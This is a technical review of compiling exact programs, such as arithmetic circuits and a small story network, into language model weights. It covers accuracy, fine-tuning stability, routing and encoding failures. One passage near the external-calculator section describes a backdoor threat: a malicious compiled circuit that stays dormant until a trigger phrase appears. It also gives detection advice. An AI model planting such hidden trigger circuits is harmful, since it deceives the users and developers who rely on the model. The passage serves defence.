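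These computers are dedicated machines, and an exact calculator would be more useful inside a model that can also process language. In *Mastering Symbolic Operations* (2024), Weng and colleagues attached compiled networks to existing language models. In *Tracr-Injection* (2025), Vergara-Browne and Soto cleared space for a compiled program inside a language model's residual stream, then retrained the model to recover its language skills. According to Sah, both methods use gradient-based training to join the exact part to the learned one.

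### Adding arithmetic to a trained model

Sah wanted to avoid training altogether. The circuits add, subtract and multiply integers of up to six digits. For multiplication, the two numbers can have at most seven digits in total.

The first problem is where to put the circuit's numbers. The residual streams of Granite 4.2 3B and Qwen 3.5 4B each contain 2,560 numbers, and training has left none unused. Sah tried to make room in Granite by removing the least important combinations of these numbers. The arithmetic was correct on 97.5% of problems, but Granite's perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 14.3 to 1,743.

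Sah therefore lengthened the residual stream by 1,140 numbers in Granite and 2,555 in Qwen. The host's original weights don't read the new numbers, and the circuit's weights don't read the old ones. At the output, both parts contribute to the scores for the next token.

They also affect each other through normalisation. Before each part of a layer, the model divides the residual stream by its root mean square, which keeps the numbers at a manageable size. The root mean square depends on the length of the list. For example, normalising (3, 4) gives about (0.85, 1.13), but normalising (3, 4, 0, 0) gives (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0). Adding zeros has made the original numbers 41% larger. If a list of d numbers gains K zeros, multiplying by

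√(d / (d + K))

corrects this exactly, apart from a tiny constant that the model adds to avoid dividing by zero. For Granite the factor is √(2,560 / 3,700), or about 0.83. Sah builds it into the weights that follow each normalisation. Without this correction, Granite's score on a set of science questions fell from 76.7% to 57.5%, and Qwen's fell from 92.7% to 38.5%.

When the circuit's numbers aren't zero, they still shrink the host's numbers slightly. Sah proves that the host's numbers change by a fraction of at most about ρ/2, where ρ is the sum of the squares of the circuit's numbers divided by the same sum for the host's. If the circuit's sum is 1% of the host's, the host's numbers change by at most about 0.5%.

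### Undoing an unknown scale

Normalisation also multiplies the circuit's numbers by a factor λ, which can vary more than 250-fold. To recover a number x, Sah stores a 1 beside it. Normalisation turns the pair (1, x) into (λ, λx), and dividing the second number by the first gives x.

A feed-forward layer can't divide directly. In Granite and Qwen, however, it can multiply one number by SiLU(s) of another, where SiLU(s) = s/(1 + e^(−s)). Sah uses this to build division out of an integral over all values of u:

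(12/π²) ∫ SiLU(−eᵘr)(−eᵘv) du = v/r

To check this, let t = eᵘr. The product inside the integral becomes (v/r) · t²/(eᵗ + 1), and du becomes dt/t. This leaves v/r times the integral of t/(eᵗ + 1) from zero to infinity, and that integral equals π²/12.

The layer approximates the integral by adding up neurons at values of u spaced 0.55 apart. Multiplying both r and v by λ only shifts the curve along this grid, so the sum hardly changes. Sah proves that the spacing causes an error of less than 7 parts in a million. Cutting the grid off at both ends and rounding the numbers add further errors. When Sah replaced the grid with a gate built for a single scale, Granite's arithmetic score fell from 96.7% to 8.3%.

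The circuit also has to collect digits from earlier tokens at exact distances. In Granite, Sah chose attention weights that give a score of 1 (before scaling) at the right distance and −0.355 or lower at every other distance within 1,024 tokens of it. A simpler design with only positive weights gave scores of at least 0.61 to wrong distances, and Granite solved only 15% of the problems with it.

In Granite, the first 11 layers collect the digits and determine whether a minus sign means subtraction or a negative number. The next 19 calculate the answer with a version of the method children learn at school, and the last 10 convert it to tokens.

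### Keeping the circuit silent

Most text contains no arithmetic, and there the circuit should have no effect at all. Sah gives it an "off" signal, which is 0 when the text has just presented a suitable problem, such as "348 * 29 =", and at least 1 otherwise. When the signal is on, it pushes the inputs of the circuit's gates down to about −307. There

SiLU(−307) = −307/(1 + e^307)

and e^307 is far too large for the number format. The computer treats it as infinity, so the gate outputs exactly zero. (This depends on standard arithmetic, and some settings that speed up calculations break it.) When the signal is 0, it adds exactly zero to the gates' inputs and doesn't disturb the calculation.

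Sah tested whether the circuit stayed silent on 10,400 pieces of text, including news articles, medical abstracts, computer code, and near misses such as decimals, algebra and sums with three numbers. It stayed silent every time in both models. After the circuit writes an answer, it goes silent again and the host finishes the sentence. This worked in 49 of 50 test sentences in Granite and all 50 in Qwen.

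### Results of the arithmetic circuits

Sah reports 99.17% accuracy for Granite and 100% for Qwen on 1,200 problems, compared with 42.2% and 61.7% for fine-tuning on 12,800 examples. These figures come from different tests, which the table lists separately.

| Test | Granite | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 problems: original model | 15.67% | 47.33% |
| 1,200 problems: digits written by the circuit | 99.17% | 100% |
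| 1,200 problems: number in the finished text | 97.08% | 99.50% |
| Second test: original model | 24.7% | 73.7% |
| Second test: fine-tuned model | 42.2% | 61.7% |
| Second test: model with circuit | 96.7% | 99.7% |

On the 1,200 problems, the higher scores count only the digits the circuit writes. The finished answers score lower because the host sometimes adds another digit after the circuit stops. Granite's remaining errors come mainly from rounding, and with a more precise number format its circuit also scored 100%.

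The circuits also beat fine-tuning by a wide margin on the second test, but the fine-tuning lasted only 400 steps and made Qwen worse at arithmetic than before. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of what good training could achieve. Mohsenvand's Sketchpad, for example, learned exact arithmetic by training.

Adding the circuit had little effect on the host models' other abilities. Over 4,392 questions on reasoning and general knowledge, Granite's score rose from 56.47% to 56.92% and Qwen's from 66.14% to 66.37%. On the 1,319 school word problems among them, Granite's score rose from 73.16% to 74.15% and Qwen's from 75.59% to 76.35%. Near-perfect arithmetic thus raised scores by only about one percentage point on problems that involve arithmetic, and Granite's gain could be due to chance.

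A longer residual stream makes every table of weights larger, even though nearly all the added entries are zero. If Sah stored them all, Granite would nearly double in size, to 7.23 billion weights. A version that keeps the circuit separate and skips the zeros avoids most of this growth, but it still took 130 milliseconds to process a 2,048-token prompt on Granite, compared with 96 for the original model.

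The circuit calculates an answer in a fixed number of layers, which limits what it can do. Sah estimates that arithmetic with 18-digit numbers would take 44 layers, but Granite has only 40. A program that repeats a step until some condition is met can't run in a single pass. It needs something like Percepta's written record, or a loop.

### Compiling one language model into another

The program in a compiled module can itself be a neural network. In *LM²*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) trained a small network to write children's stories one character at a time, then compiled it into the chat model Qwen3.5-0.8B. When a user asks for a story, Qwen writes the first sentence and the small network continues.

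An earlier system, Divyansh Agrawal's QwenPU, ran a story model called stories260K on a processor compiled into the weights of a host language model. The processor carries out the story model's calculations a few at a time, so each character of the story takes about 25,000 of the host's tokens. Chawla and Dhiman instead turn each neuron of the story model directly into neurons of the host, so each character takes one token.

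To make this possible, they trained a network whose hidden neurons are either on or off. Each neuron adds up its inputs to get a whole number z and outputs 1 if z is at least a threshold θ. Two relu neurons in the host can do the same:

relu(z − θ + 1) − relu(z − θ)

Suppose θ is 5. If z is 7, the result is 3 − 2 = 1. If z is 4, it is 0 − 0 = 0. For any whole number z, the first term is exactly one more than the second if z is at least θ, and both terms are zero otherwise.

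The host stores numbers in bfloat16, which keeps only eight significant binary digits. This format can represent every whole number up to 256, but only the even ones between 256 and 512. If z is 256 above the threshold, the first term should be 257, but the computer rounds it to 256. The gate then gives 256 − 256 = 0, which turns off a neuron that should be on.

Chawla and Dhiman rule this out by limiting the range of z. If z lies between ℓ and u, the gate is exact as long as u − θ + 1 is at most 256. A mirror-image gate, which tests whether z is below the threshold, is exact as long as θ − ℓ is at most 256. These two quantities add to u − ℓ + 1. If u − ℓ is at most 511, they can't both exceed 256, so at least one gate is exact.

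The network's design keeps every neuron within this limit. In the first layer, each neuron adds 24 numbers between −7 and 7, so its range is at most 2 × 7 × 24 = 336. In the next two layers, every weight is −1, 0 or 1, and each neuron has at most 500 nonzero weights. The scores of the 64 possible characters stay between −128 and 128, so any two differ by at most 256. The host compares all 2,016 pairs of characters to find the winner.

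These restrictions make the model larger and its text worse. The combined model takes up 18.1 GB, about ten times as much as the host alone. The story network has more than 20 times as many weights as stories260K but predicts text less well, at 1.145 bits per character compared with 0.894 (lower is better). It therefore gives the correct next character a probability of about 45% on average (geometric mean), while stories260K gives it about 54%. The comparison slightly favours stories260K, because Chawla and Dhiman measured it at full precision and QwenPU runs a compressed version. In the stories from LM², the characters become inconsistent within a few sentences.

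LM²'s size is also a drawback compared with QwenPU. In a host of the same size, LM² takes up about 56 GB, while QwenPU takes up 26.7 GB.

### What the proofs cover

Sah gives pen-and-paper proofs for the circuit's building blocks, including the division method, the fetching of numbers from other tokens and the correction for normalisation. One proof concerns carrying in multiplication, where the circuit must detect whether a sum has reached the next multiple of ten. Its threshold is halfway between two whole numbers, so it decides correctly if the error is below 0.5. For sums up to 81, Sah proves that the error stays below 0.15 in 32-bit arithmetic. In bfloat16, which Sah used for most of the tests, the worst-case error is 1.43, so the proof doesn't apply.

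No theorem covers the whole circuit, from reading a problem to writing its answer. Sah provides scripts that check the constants in the proofs to 50 digits and test many individual cases, but states that these are not machine-checked proofs and don't replace checking by a mathematician. Whole numbers with up to six digits, including negative ones, form about four trillion pairs, so 1,200 problems are a tiny sample. In this report's terms, the arithmetic circuits are tested components made of parts with paper proofs. Sketchpad has the stronger guarantee because its check covered every case.

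Sah came closer to verifying a second circuit, which evaluates logical formulas such as "True AND NOT False OR True". The circuit accepts only 576 formulas, and Sah tested each one in three prompt formats. Both models with the circuit got all 1,728 prompts right, while Granite without it got 13%. These tests cover every possible case for those prompt formats on the same hardware and software. The result doesn't extend to formulas placed in other text, because normalisation and token fetching depend on the surrounding text.

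For LM², the argument about ranges shows on paper that the gates are exact. Chawla and Dhiman also compared the compiled network with a whole-number version of the same network over runs of 300 characters, and every character matched, though they note that the check isn't exhaustive. Even a complete proof would show only that the host reproduces the story network exactly. The story network learned to write from examples, and nobody has specified what a correct story is, so compiling it makes its behaviour repeatable but not reliable.

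One way to get a stronger guarantee would be to prove the compiler correct. The proof would have to show that the weights compiled from any accepted program give the right result for all permitted inputs, even with the rounding of a real computer. Every compiled program would then come with a guarantee, much as Tzamos claims for Percepta's interpreter.

### Why not use an external calculator?

A much simpler solution is a program outside the model that detects an arithmetic problem, computes the answer in Python and inserts it into the text. Sah tested such a program with Granite. The program got all 1,200 problems right, added no weights and left Granite's predictions unchanged.

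Sah accepts that this is straightforward when the system can pause the model and run other code, but gives three reasons for putting the calculation in the weights:

- Some secure or regulated systems don't allow a model to run outside code, and letting it run arbitrary Python gives attackers another way in. A compiled circuit travels in the same file as the model.
- A server that handles many conversations at once doesn't have to interrupt any of them to call a tool.
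- The circuit adds less than 0.1% to the number of calculations, if the software skips the zeros.

The first reason is the most convincing, but it applies to fewer systems than it may seem. A calculator that accepts only two numbers and an operation doesn't need to run arbitrary Python, so an attacker has much less to exploit. The third reason concerns calculations, not time. The time taken to read a long prompt increased by about a third on Granite and by half on Qwen.

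Tzamos instead argues that an external tool returns an answer without showing its working, whereas Percepta's transformer writes down every step. But an external program can also keep a log, and Sah's circuits leave no written record. Chawla and Dhiman do not claim that their method is better than running a small story model separately. They point out that a separate model can run on the same computer, may need fewer resources and is easier to update.

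Language models sometimes ignore a correct result from a tool, as Xu and colleagues found. A compiled circuit can prevent this, but so can an external program that inserts its answer directly into the text. In the failures Sah traced where the circuit had the right answer, the circuit raised the score of each correct digit by at least 66. This multiplies that digit's odds by more than 10²⁸, so the host has practically no chance of writing a different digit while the circuit is active.

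On present evidence, an external calculator is a better choice than a compiled circuit for a system that can call other software. The calculator's code can have an ordinary machine-checked proof, and retraining the language model doesn't change that code. Compiled circuits make more sense when the model can't call other software.

They also bring a security risk. A malicious circuit could stay inactive until a particular phrase appeared, just as Sah's stays inactive until the input contains a sum. Sah warns that ordinary tests can't reliably reveal such a circuit because they are unlikely to contain the phrase. Sah recommends comparing a model's dimensions with the official ones, searching its weights for isolated blocks and unusually large negative values, and using cryptographic fingerprints to confirm where the files came from.

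## Does a compiled module survive further training?

Developers often fine-tune a language model for new tasks, and by default this changes all of its weights, including those of a compiled module. A developer can allow this, train the model to imitate the compiled program instead of installing it, or freeze the module and train only what surrounds it.

### Why the loss doesn't protect the program

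The loss depends only on a network's outputs for the training examples, not on how it computes them or what it would output for other inputs. Suppose a compiled adder carries a one whenever two digits add up to more than 9.5. Any threshold between 9 and 10 would work equally well. If no pair of digits in the fine-tuning data adds up to 8, 9, 10 or 11, every threshold between 7 and 12 gives the same loss. Training could then move the threshold to 11 without increasing the loss, and the adder would get 5 + 5 wrong.

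Weights can drift like this for at least two reasons. If the module already answers every arithmetic example correctly, those examples hardly affect its weights, but examples of other tasks may still change them. Many training methods also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step whether or not that lowers the loss.

*ALTA* (2024) presents another compiler for transformers and a procedure for finding the minimal version of a program with respect to a training set. Training on that set does nothing to preserve the parts of the program that the minimal version leaves out.

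### A program that exists but that training doesn't find

In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) compared a written program with a learned one in the same kind of network, an early language model called BERT. Each problem gave some facts and rules about a person called Alice and asked whether a statement about her followed. For example, given that Alice is smart, that smart people are evil and that evil people are sad, proving that Alice is sad takes two steps. The problems needed up to six steps.

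Zhang and colleagues worked out weights by hand. The first layer sorts the text into facts and rules, and each later layer applies all the rules once. With these weights, the model solved every problem. They then trained an ordinary BERT on problems generated in two ways. In one, they chose the facts and rules at random and worked out the answers. In the other, they chose the answers first and wrote rules to fit them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and guessing would score about 50%.

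| Weights | Test problems | 1 step | 3 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | either kind | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained on rules-first problems | rules-first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 95.5 |
| Trained on rules-first problems | answers-first | 99.8 | 96.0 | 57.3 |
| Trained on answers-first problems | answers-first | 100 | 99.9 | 99.0 |
| Trained on answers-first problems | rules-first | 66.9 | 54.2 | 69.2 |

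The trained networks had learned shortcuts. The more rules a problem has, the more statements follow from them, so the number of rules is a clue to the answer. Among rules-first problems with 80 rules, the answer was "true" 92.7% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues removed most of this clue from the training data, the score rose from 57.3% to 68.1%. Removing several clues at once quickly becomes impractical. For one combination of three clues, they would have had to generate at least 56 times as many problems.

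*Augmenting Language Models With Composable Differentiable Libraries* (Saldyt and Kambhampati, 2024) describes this work as showing that gradient descent immediately deviates from a program compiled into BERT. However, the 2022 paper and its appendices report no training that starts from the handwritten weights. The paper shows that training can fail to find a correct program, not that it destroys one already in place. Saldyt and Kambhampati may have had a later version in mind.

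The handwritten weights do look easy to damage. To check a rule with three conditions, the network adds up their truth values, which are between 0.8 and 1 for a true condition and between 0 and 0.2 for a false one. It then turns the sum s into

10 × [relu(s − 2.3) − relu(s − 2.4)]

Three true conditions add up to at least 2.4, so the output is 1. If one is false, the sum is at most 2.2, so the output is 0. If training changed the 2.4 to 2.5, a sum of 3 would give 2 instead of 1. In the next layer, two true conditions worth 2 each would then add up to 4, which would trigger a rule even though its third condition is false.

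### What happened when researchers trained compiled programs

In *Adaptive Neural Compilation* (2016), Bunel, Desmaison and colleagues trained compiled programs to make them faster. Their network represents each line of a program as scores for which instruction and values to use. A softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If the correct choices score much higher than the others, the network runs the program exactly.

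However, such a network hardly learns. When a softmax gives a choice probability p, p changes with that choice's score at a rate of p(1 − p). If there are two choices and the correct one's score is 20 higher, p is about two billionths below 1, so the rate is also about two billionths. Bunel and colleagues therefore started training from a blurred version of the program, in which the correct choice was the most likely one but no longer almost certain. Tiny gradients can happen to protect an exact program, but not reliably, because weight decay doesn't depend on the gradient and many compiled weights don't feed into a softmax.

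The training data for most tasks had a regularity that a faster program could exploit. Bunel and colleagues counted a run as successful if the new program was faster and solved every test problem that had the same regularity.

| Task | Regularity in the data | Steps before | Steps after (best program) | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up item k in a list | k is always the same | 6 | 4 | 37% |
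| Follow k links in a chain | links are in order in memory | 18 | 11 | 19% |
| Sort a list | only the start is unsorted | 38 | 18 | 74% |
| Add 1 to every item | all items are equal, list length is fixed | 40 | 16 | 84% |

The original programs worked on any input, but some of the faster learned ones didn't. In the first task, the network could store the address of the one item it always had to find, which would be wrong for any other k. In the second, only some of the learned programs still worked for every k. In the last, the network saved time by writing to several places at once with blurred probabilities, and its output had a confidence of only about 90%. Bunel and colleagues wanted this kind of specialisation, but a proof about the original program would not cover the specialised one.

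Using a program as a starting point for training is an old idea. *Spec2Weights* (2026) reports that in 1994 Towell and Shavlik compiled rules into a network's initial weights and then trained the network.

In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) compiled search algorithms into graph networks, which pass information between connected points, and then trained them further. They report that training could move the network away from the correct solution, depending on the random order of the training data. They expected compiled programs to be unstable because each important variable depends on a single number. With four points, for example, the compiled network labels them 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and picks the label nearest to its result, so an error of more than 0.125 makes it pick the wrong point. With more points, the tolerance is smaller.

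This appears to be the only test from 2025 or 2026 that trains a network after compiling a program into it. No published test seems to fine-tune a modern language model containing a compiled module, let the module's weights change, and then measure whether the module still works.

Training can change how a compiled program works even when the program's own weights are frozen. In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) tried to shrink compiled transformers by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They froze the compiled weights and trained only a matrix that every layer uses to read from and write to the residual stream. The loss penalised wrong answers and any difference from the original program's output at each layer.

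A compressed sorting program still gave nearly perfect answers, but the average cosine similarity between its layers' outputs and the original's was only about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The original marked an item's place in the sorted list by putting a 1 in the residual stream position reserved for that place. The compressed version seems to have represented the place by the size of a single number instead. A proof that relied on the original encoding would no longer apply, even though tests of the program's answers would find almost no errors.

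### Training a host to imitate a program

Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, trained an existing language model, GPT-2-large, to imitate compiled programs. Despite the method's name, no compiled weights go into the host. The compiled program runs separately as a teacher, and the training loss has three equally weighted parts:

L = L_answers + L_program + L_text

The first part of the loss penalises wrong answers, the middle part penalises differences between the host's internal state and the program's, and the last part penalises changes in how the host predicts ordinary text. To compute the middle part, a trained table converts the host's residual stream after each layer into the program's format, and 1 − cos(host, program) is averaged over the layers. The result is 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction at every layer.

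During training, Vergara-Browne and Soto also replaced everything in the host's residual stream outside the program's variables with numbers from a different example. They did this after the last imitated layer to make the host use what it had copied.

They compared this method with fine-tuning that used only the first and last parts of the loss. The second column below shows whether the compiled program itself can handle each test.

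| Test | Within the program's range? | Imitation | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sums | yes | 95.0% | 99.7% |
| Sums that carry all the way, such as 299 + 1 | yes | 47.8% | 49.1% |
| Four-digit sums | no | 0.9% | 6.6% |
| Ordinary bracket matching | yes | 99.9% | 100% |
| Brackets with the last one missing | yes | 96.6% | 75.3% |
| Bracket strings up to three times as long | no | 98.5% | 88.6% |
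| A new type of bracket | no | 99.1% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary counting of x's among y's | yes | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| Counting x's with no y's present | yes | 21.9% | 33.3% |

The 0.9% on four-digit sums is weak evidence about whether the program survived, because the program handles only three digits. The 47.8% is more informative, since the compiled program gets all of those sums right. The host had evidently learned something other than the full addition program, even though it got 95% of ordinary sums right.

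Bracket matching transferred much better, but the program can't fully explain that success, because the host also did well on two tests the program can't handle. Every correct answer in the missing-bracket test is "no", so a tendency to answer "no" would also raise the score. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences between the methods mean little.

Vergara-Browne and Soto have better evidence that the host uses the copied variables for bracket matching. Adding noise to the part of the residual stream that holds them reduced accuracy much more than adding the same amount elsewhere. The host therefore used information from the program, but the program's guarantee doesn't cover the host. To get a guarantee for the host, someone would have to verify its new weights from scratch.

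### Freezing the module and training around it

Freezing a module means leaving its weights out of the training update. The gradient can still pass through the module to earlier layers, so those layers can learn what to send it. *Program-as-Weights* (2026) uses the same technique with a frozen interpreter that is itself a learned model.

In 2024, Saldyt and Kambhampati added a frozen library of compiled programs near the end of Meta's LLaMA 3.2 language model. The model reads a request, chooses a program and supplies its inputs. They trained the model using only the correct final answers, so nobody had to label which program it should choose or which inputs it should supply.

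The library has to accept uncertain inputs so that the gradient can pass through it. Suppose the model assigns probability 0.9 to a number being 2 and 0.1 to it being 3, and the number has to be multiplied by 4. The library looks up both answers and returns 8 with probability 0.9 and 12 with probability 0.1.

The version of LLaMA with 1 billion weights learned to use the calculator perfectly within 9 passes through the training data when numbers could take 128 values, and within 4 passes when they could take 256. A tiny language model trained from scratch also reached 100% on requests such as "Add 3 and 4", though it needed 132 passes.

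Sorting letters went much worse, although the library contained an exact sorting routine. Accuracy was 36.5% for strings of 8 letters, 35.0% for 10 and 33.4% for 12. One possible reason is the long path that the gradient has to travel. The calculator looks up its answer in a table, but the sorting routine has 42 instructions and often runs hundreds of them because it contains loops. If s₀ is the information that the model sends and s_T is the state after T steps, the gradient reaching the model is

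∂L/∂s₀ = ∂L/∂s_T × J_T × … × J₂ × J₁

where each J is the Jacobian of one step. If each step shrinks the gradient by 2%, about 0.2% of it is left after 300 steps. If each step enlarges it by 2%, it grows about 380-fold. Either way, the model gets a poor signal about how to change its inputs.

The evidence for this explanation is mixed. In a smaller experiment, Saldyt and Kambhampati trained a simple network to use a program that computes Fibonacci numbers. With the smaller of two number ranges, accuracy was 86% after 8 program steps, 46% after 32 and 100% after 48, so a long path doesn't always prevent learning, at least over these distances.

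They attribute the poor sorting results mostly to the difficulty of extracting the letters. LLaMA often reads several letters as a single token, and the training gave it no direct help in separating them. If accuracy counts whole strings, occasional reading errors would be enough to cause poor results. A model that independently read each letter correctly 90% of the time would get all 10 right in only 35% of cases, even with perfect sorting. But the same model would score 43% on 8 letters and 28% on 12, a steeper fall than in the experiment, so this can't be the whole explanation.

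Saldyt and Kambhampati suggest training the host with a component that is easy to learn to use, then replacing it with a more general one. In their experiments, a simple network learned to use a lookup table much faster than an arithmetic circuit. Once the host has learned to send the right inputs, a developer could replace the table with the circuit or even an ordinary calculator. A verified replacement that accepts the same inputs doesn't need to be part of the training.

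### What different protections preserve

Developers can protect a compiled module before, during or after training.

| Protection | What it preserves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing | the module's weights | the host can still change around it |
| Gradient mask | chosen weights within a larger table | other parts of the update may still change them |
| Penalty for changing weights | approximate similarity to the program | small changes can still break exactness |
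| Hash check | nothing, but it detects changes | someone must restore the original |
| New proof after training | the guarantee, for the new weights | it may be expensive or may fail |
| Compiling after training | the original program | the host can't learn to use it during training |

A gradient mask sets the gradient to zero for chosen weights. This is useful when compiled weights share a table with trainable ones, but weight decay can still shrink the compiled weights. With a step size of 0.0001 and a decay setting of 0.1, each step multiplies a weight by 0.99999. After 10,000 steps, the weight has lost almost 10% of its value, even if its gradient was always zero. The mask therefore has to cover the whole update, including weight decay.

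The mask must also cover the zero weights that keep Sah's arithmetic circuit separate from the host, because training could turn any of them into a connection. Sah's compact version leaves these weights out, so it has no unused connections to train.

A penalty for changing weights is weaker. Bunel and colleagues suggest a version that pulls weights towards the original program and fades during training. If the penalty stays on and equals λ(θ − θ₀)², where θ₀ is the compiled value of a weight, training settles where

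θ = θ₀ − g/(2λ)

and g is the gradient of the rest of the loss. A larger λ keeps the weight closer to its original value, but the weight stays exactly the same only if g is zero.

A hash check calculates a short fingerprint of the module's stored weights before and after training. With a modern cryptographic hash, any change to the weights is practically certain to change the fingerprint. The check doesn't show whether a change is harmless or dangerous, and it doesn't detect changes elsewhere in the host.

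Proving the property again is the only one of these protections that both lets the weights change and gives a guarantee. Mohsenvand's repeated checks of Sketchpad worked this way, but most compiled modules have far too many possible inputs to check them all. *Spec2Weights* points out that networks written from a specification are easy to certify because their weights are small integers or short binary fractions. Ordinary training would replace these with less convenient numbers, so the new proof could be harder than the first.

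A developer can often avoid the problem by training the host before compiling the module. Sah's circuits need no training, so a developer could remove the circuit, fine-tune the host and then compile the circuit again.

Sah's compiler normally starts by measuring the typical size of the host's internal numbers. Fine-tuning could change these sizes, but rough estimates work almost as well as measurements. When Sah estimated the sizes from the weights alone, without running any text through the host, arithmetic accuracy fell from 96.7% to 96.3% in Granite and from 99.7% to 97.0% in Qwen.

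Compiling the circuit in after training works for Sah because the circuit recognises arithmetic problems and writes the answers itself. LLaMA had to learn what to send to its calculator, so during training it needed the calculator or a stand-in that accepted the same inputs.

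## What goes wrong between the learned part and the verified part?

A host model that uses an exact module has to detect when the module is needed, send it the right input and use the answer properly. The module's proof covers none of these steps.

### Following one request

Suppose someone asks a language model what 48 chairs cost at 37 dollars each, and the model contains a verified multiplication module. Four things have to go right:

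1. The router sends the request to the module.
2. The model extracts the right inputs, 48 and 37.
3. The module computes 1,776.
4. The model uses 1,776 in its reply.

If these steps succeed 99%, 98%, 100% and 99% of the time, the whole request succeeds with probability

0.99 × 0.98 × 1 × 0.99 ≈ 0.96

Each rate here is conditional on every earlier step having succeeded. Multiplying rates measured over all requests could give the wrong overall rate, because one badly worded question may cause both the router and the extraction step to fail.

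The module is already perfect, so more work on it can't raise the 96%. Halving the extraction errors would raise it to 97%. At the current rate, a task that needs ten such requests in a row would succeed only about 67% of the time, if failures on different requests are independent.

*Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Chang, Flokas and colleagues, 2023) discusses a real chain of this kind, in which a network reads the handwritten digits in a photographed Sudoku and a solver then completes the puzzle. The network reads 99.2% of digits correctly, but an average puzzle starts with 36.2 of them, so the chance of reading them all correctly is about 0.992 to the power of 36.2, or 74.8%. Even a perfect solver would therefore get about a quarter of the puzzles wrong.

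### Requests that go to the wrong place

LM² has a small story generator compiled into a chat model. Its router asks the chat model whether the user's message requests a story, and a program compares the model's scores for "yes" and "no". Chawla and Dhiman tried 60 messages. All 30 story requests went to the generator, but so did 4 of the 30 other messages. These four asked for a haiku, a limerick, the history of the Eiffel Tower, and something about a story the user had already read.

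That is 93% accuracy, but half of the test messages were story requests. If only 50 of every 1,000 real messages asked for a story, a router with the same error rates would send the generator those 50 and about 127 others, so the generator couldn't handle most of the requests it received. A larger host model routed all 60 messages correctly, which shows only that its error rate on similar messages is below about 5%, with 95% confidence.

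The arithmetic circuits that Sah compiled into Granite and Qwen activate on fixed patterns in the text, and Sah designed them to stay inactive in doubtful cases. One version of the Granite circuit also activated on sums that began with a dollar sign, in all 50 tests. The final version doesn't activate on these, but it also misses "888+-25=", a valid problem, because the model reads "+-" as a single token. The host model then does the sum itself, and the reply doesn't show that the exact circuit wasn't used.

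### Correct answers in the wrong format

One version of Sah's circuit nearly halved Granite's score on 60 school word problems, mostly by writing correct results in the wrong format. It split 1245 into "1", "2", "4" and "5" instead of Granite's usual "1" and "245". With the circuit, Granite got 19 problems wrong that it had previously got right, and got none right that it had previously got wrong.

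Sah traced 5 of these failures to Granite reading the separate digits as decimals, 9 to Granite splitting the number into pieces, and 4 to digit sequences to which Granite assigns very low probability. When Sah compared formats on 100 problems, Granite scored 36% with single digits, 35% with single digits separated by spaces, and 73% with digits in groups of three.

Qwen 3.5 reads every number one digit at a time, so single digits are the right format for it. A developer who moves a module to another host therefore has to check the format again, even if the module hasn't changed.

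The host can also spoil an answer after the module has finished. On Sah's 1,200 arithmetic problems, the Granite circuit wrote the right digits 1,190 times, but only 1,089 of the finished texts contained the right number. The last step of the chain thus succeeded about 92% of the time. Granite sometimes added a decimal point and more digits to a complete whole number. The last step mostly failed on bare sums, where 87% of the finished numbers were right, compared with 98% for sums inside sentences.

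### When the encoding drifts

Fine-tuning can also change how the host represents a number, while a frozen module goes on reading it in the old way.

Suppose the host represents the number n as an arrow of length n in a fixed direction, and the module measures how far the arrow extends in that direction and rounds to the nearest whole number. Fine-tuning then rotates the host's arrows by 10 degrees. The module now measures

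n × cos 10° ≈ 0.985n

A 20 gives 19.70, which still rounds to 20, but a 50 gives 49.24, which rounds to 49. Every whole number from 33 upwards comes out wrong, so a developer who tests only small sums will miss the fault. The module's weights haven't changed, and it still computes correctly on the input it receives, but that input is wrong.

A second input can make the fault easier to find. Suppose the module reads a second number along a direction at right angles to the first number's arrow, and the rotation turns that arrow towards the second direction. The first number, n, then adds 0.174n to the second reading. Even when n is only 3, this adds 0.52, which is enough to turn a 0 into a 1.

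Tests should therefore include the largest permitted inputs, and the developer should check the module's unrounded readings. A reading that has changed from 20.00 to 19.70 reveals the rotation even though the final answer is still right.

The 10-degree figure is invented, and finding the real one would require measuring the model in question. For comparison, the cosine similarity of 0.8 in Lindner and colleagues' compressed sorting program corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees, although the cause there was compression rather than fine-tuning.

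### Right answers from wrong meanings

Even without drift, the learned part may never have used the intended meaning. An XOR module takes two bits and outputs 1 if they differ. Suppose a learned network looks at photographs of two switches and sends the module a 1 for each switch that is on. If the network instead learns to send 1 for "off", both bits are inverted, but they still differ in exactly the same cases:

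| Switches | Intended bits | Inverted bits | XOR of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| off, off | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| off, on | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| on, off | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| on, on | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

If training uses only the final answers, the intended and inverted bits give the same loss, so no amount of extra data will favour the intended ones. The fault appears when someone uses the bits for another purpose, such as an AND module that should output 1 when both switches are on. Training on both tasks from the start would have prevented the fault, because inverted bits make the AND module's output wrong.

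Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, call this a reasoning shortcut. The system fits the training answers as well as possible, but its intermediate concepts don't have their intended meanings. They also show how to count the shortcuts. Let g be the true concepts behind an input, α(g) the concepts that the network reports, and β the fixed rule that turns concepts into an answer. The network can learn any α for which

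β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

The XOR of three bits has eight possible inputs, and four combinations of bits lead to each answer. For each input, the network can report any of the four combinations that give the right answer, so 4⁸ = 65,536 functions are always right, but only one is intended. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as when two concepts can be swapped without violating any rule.

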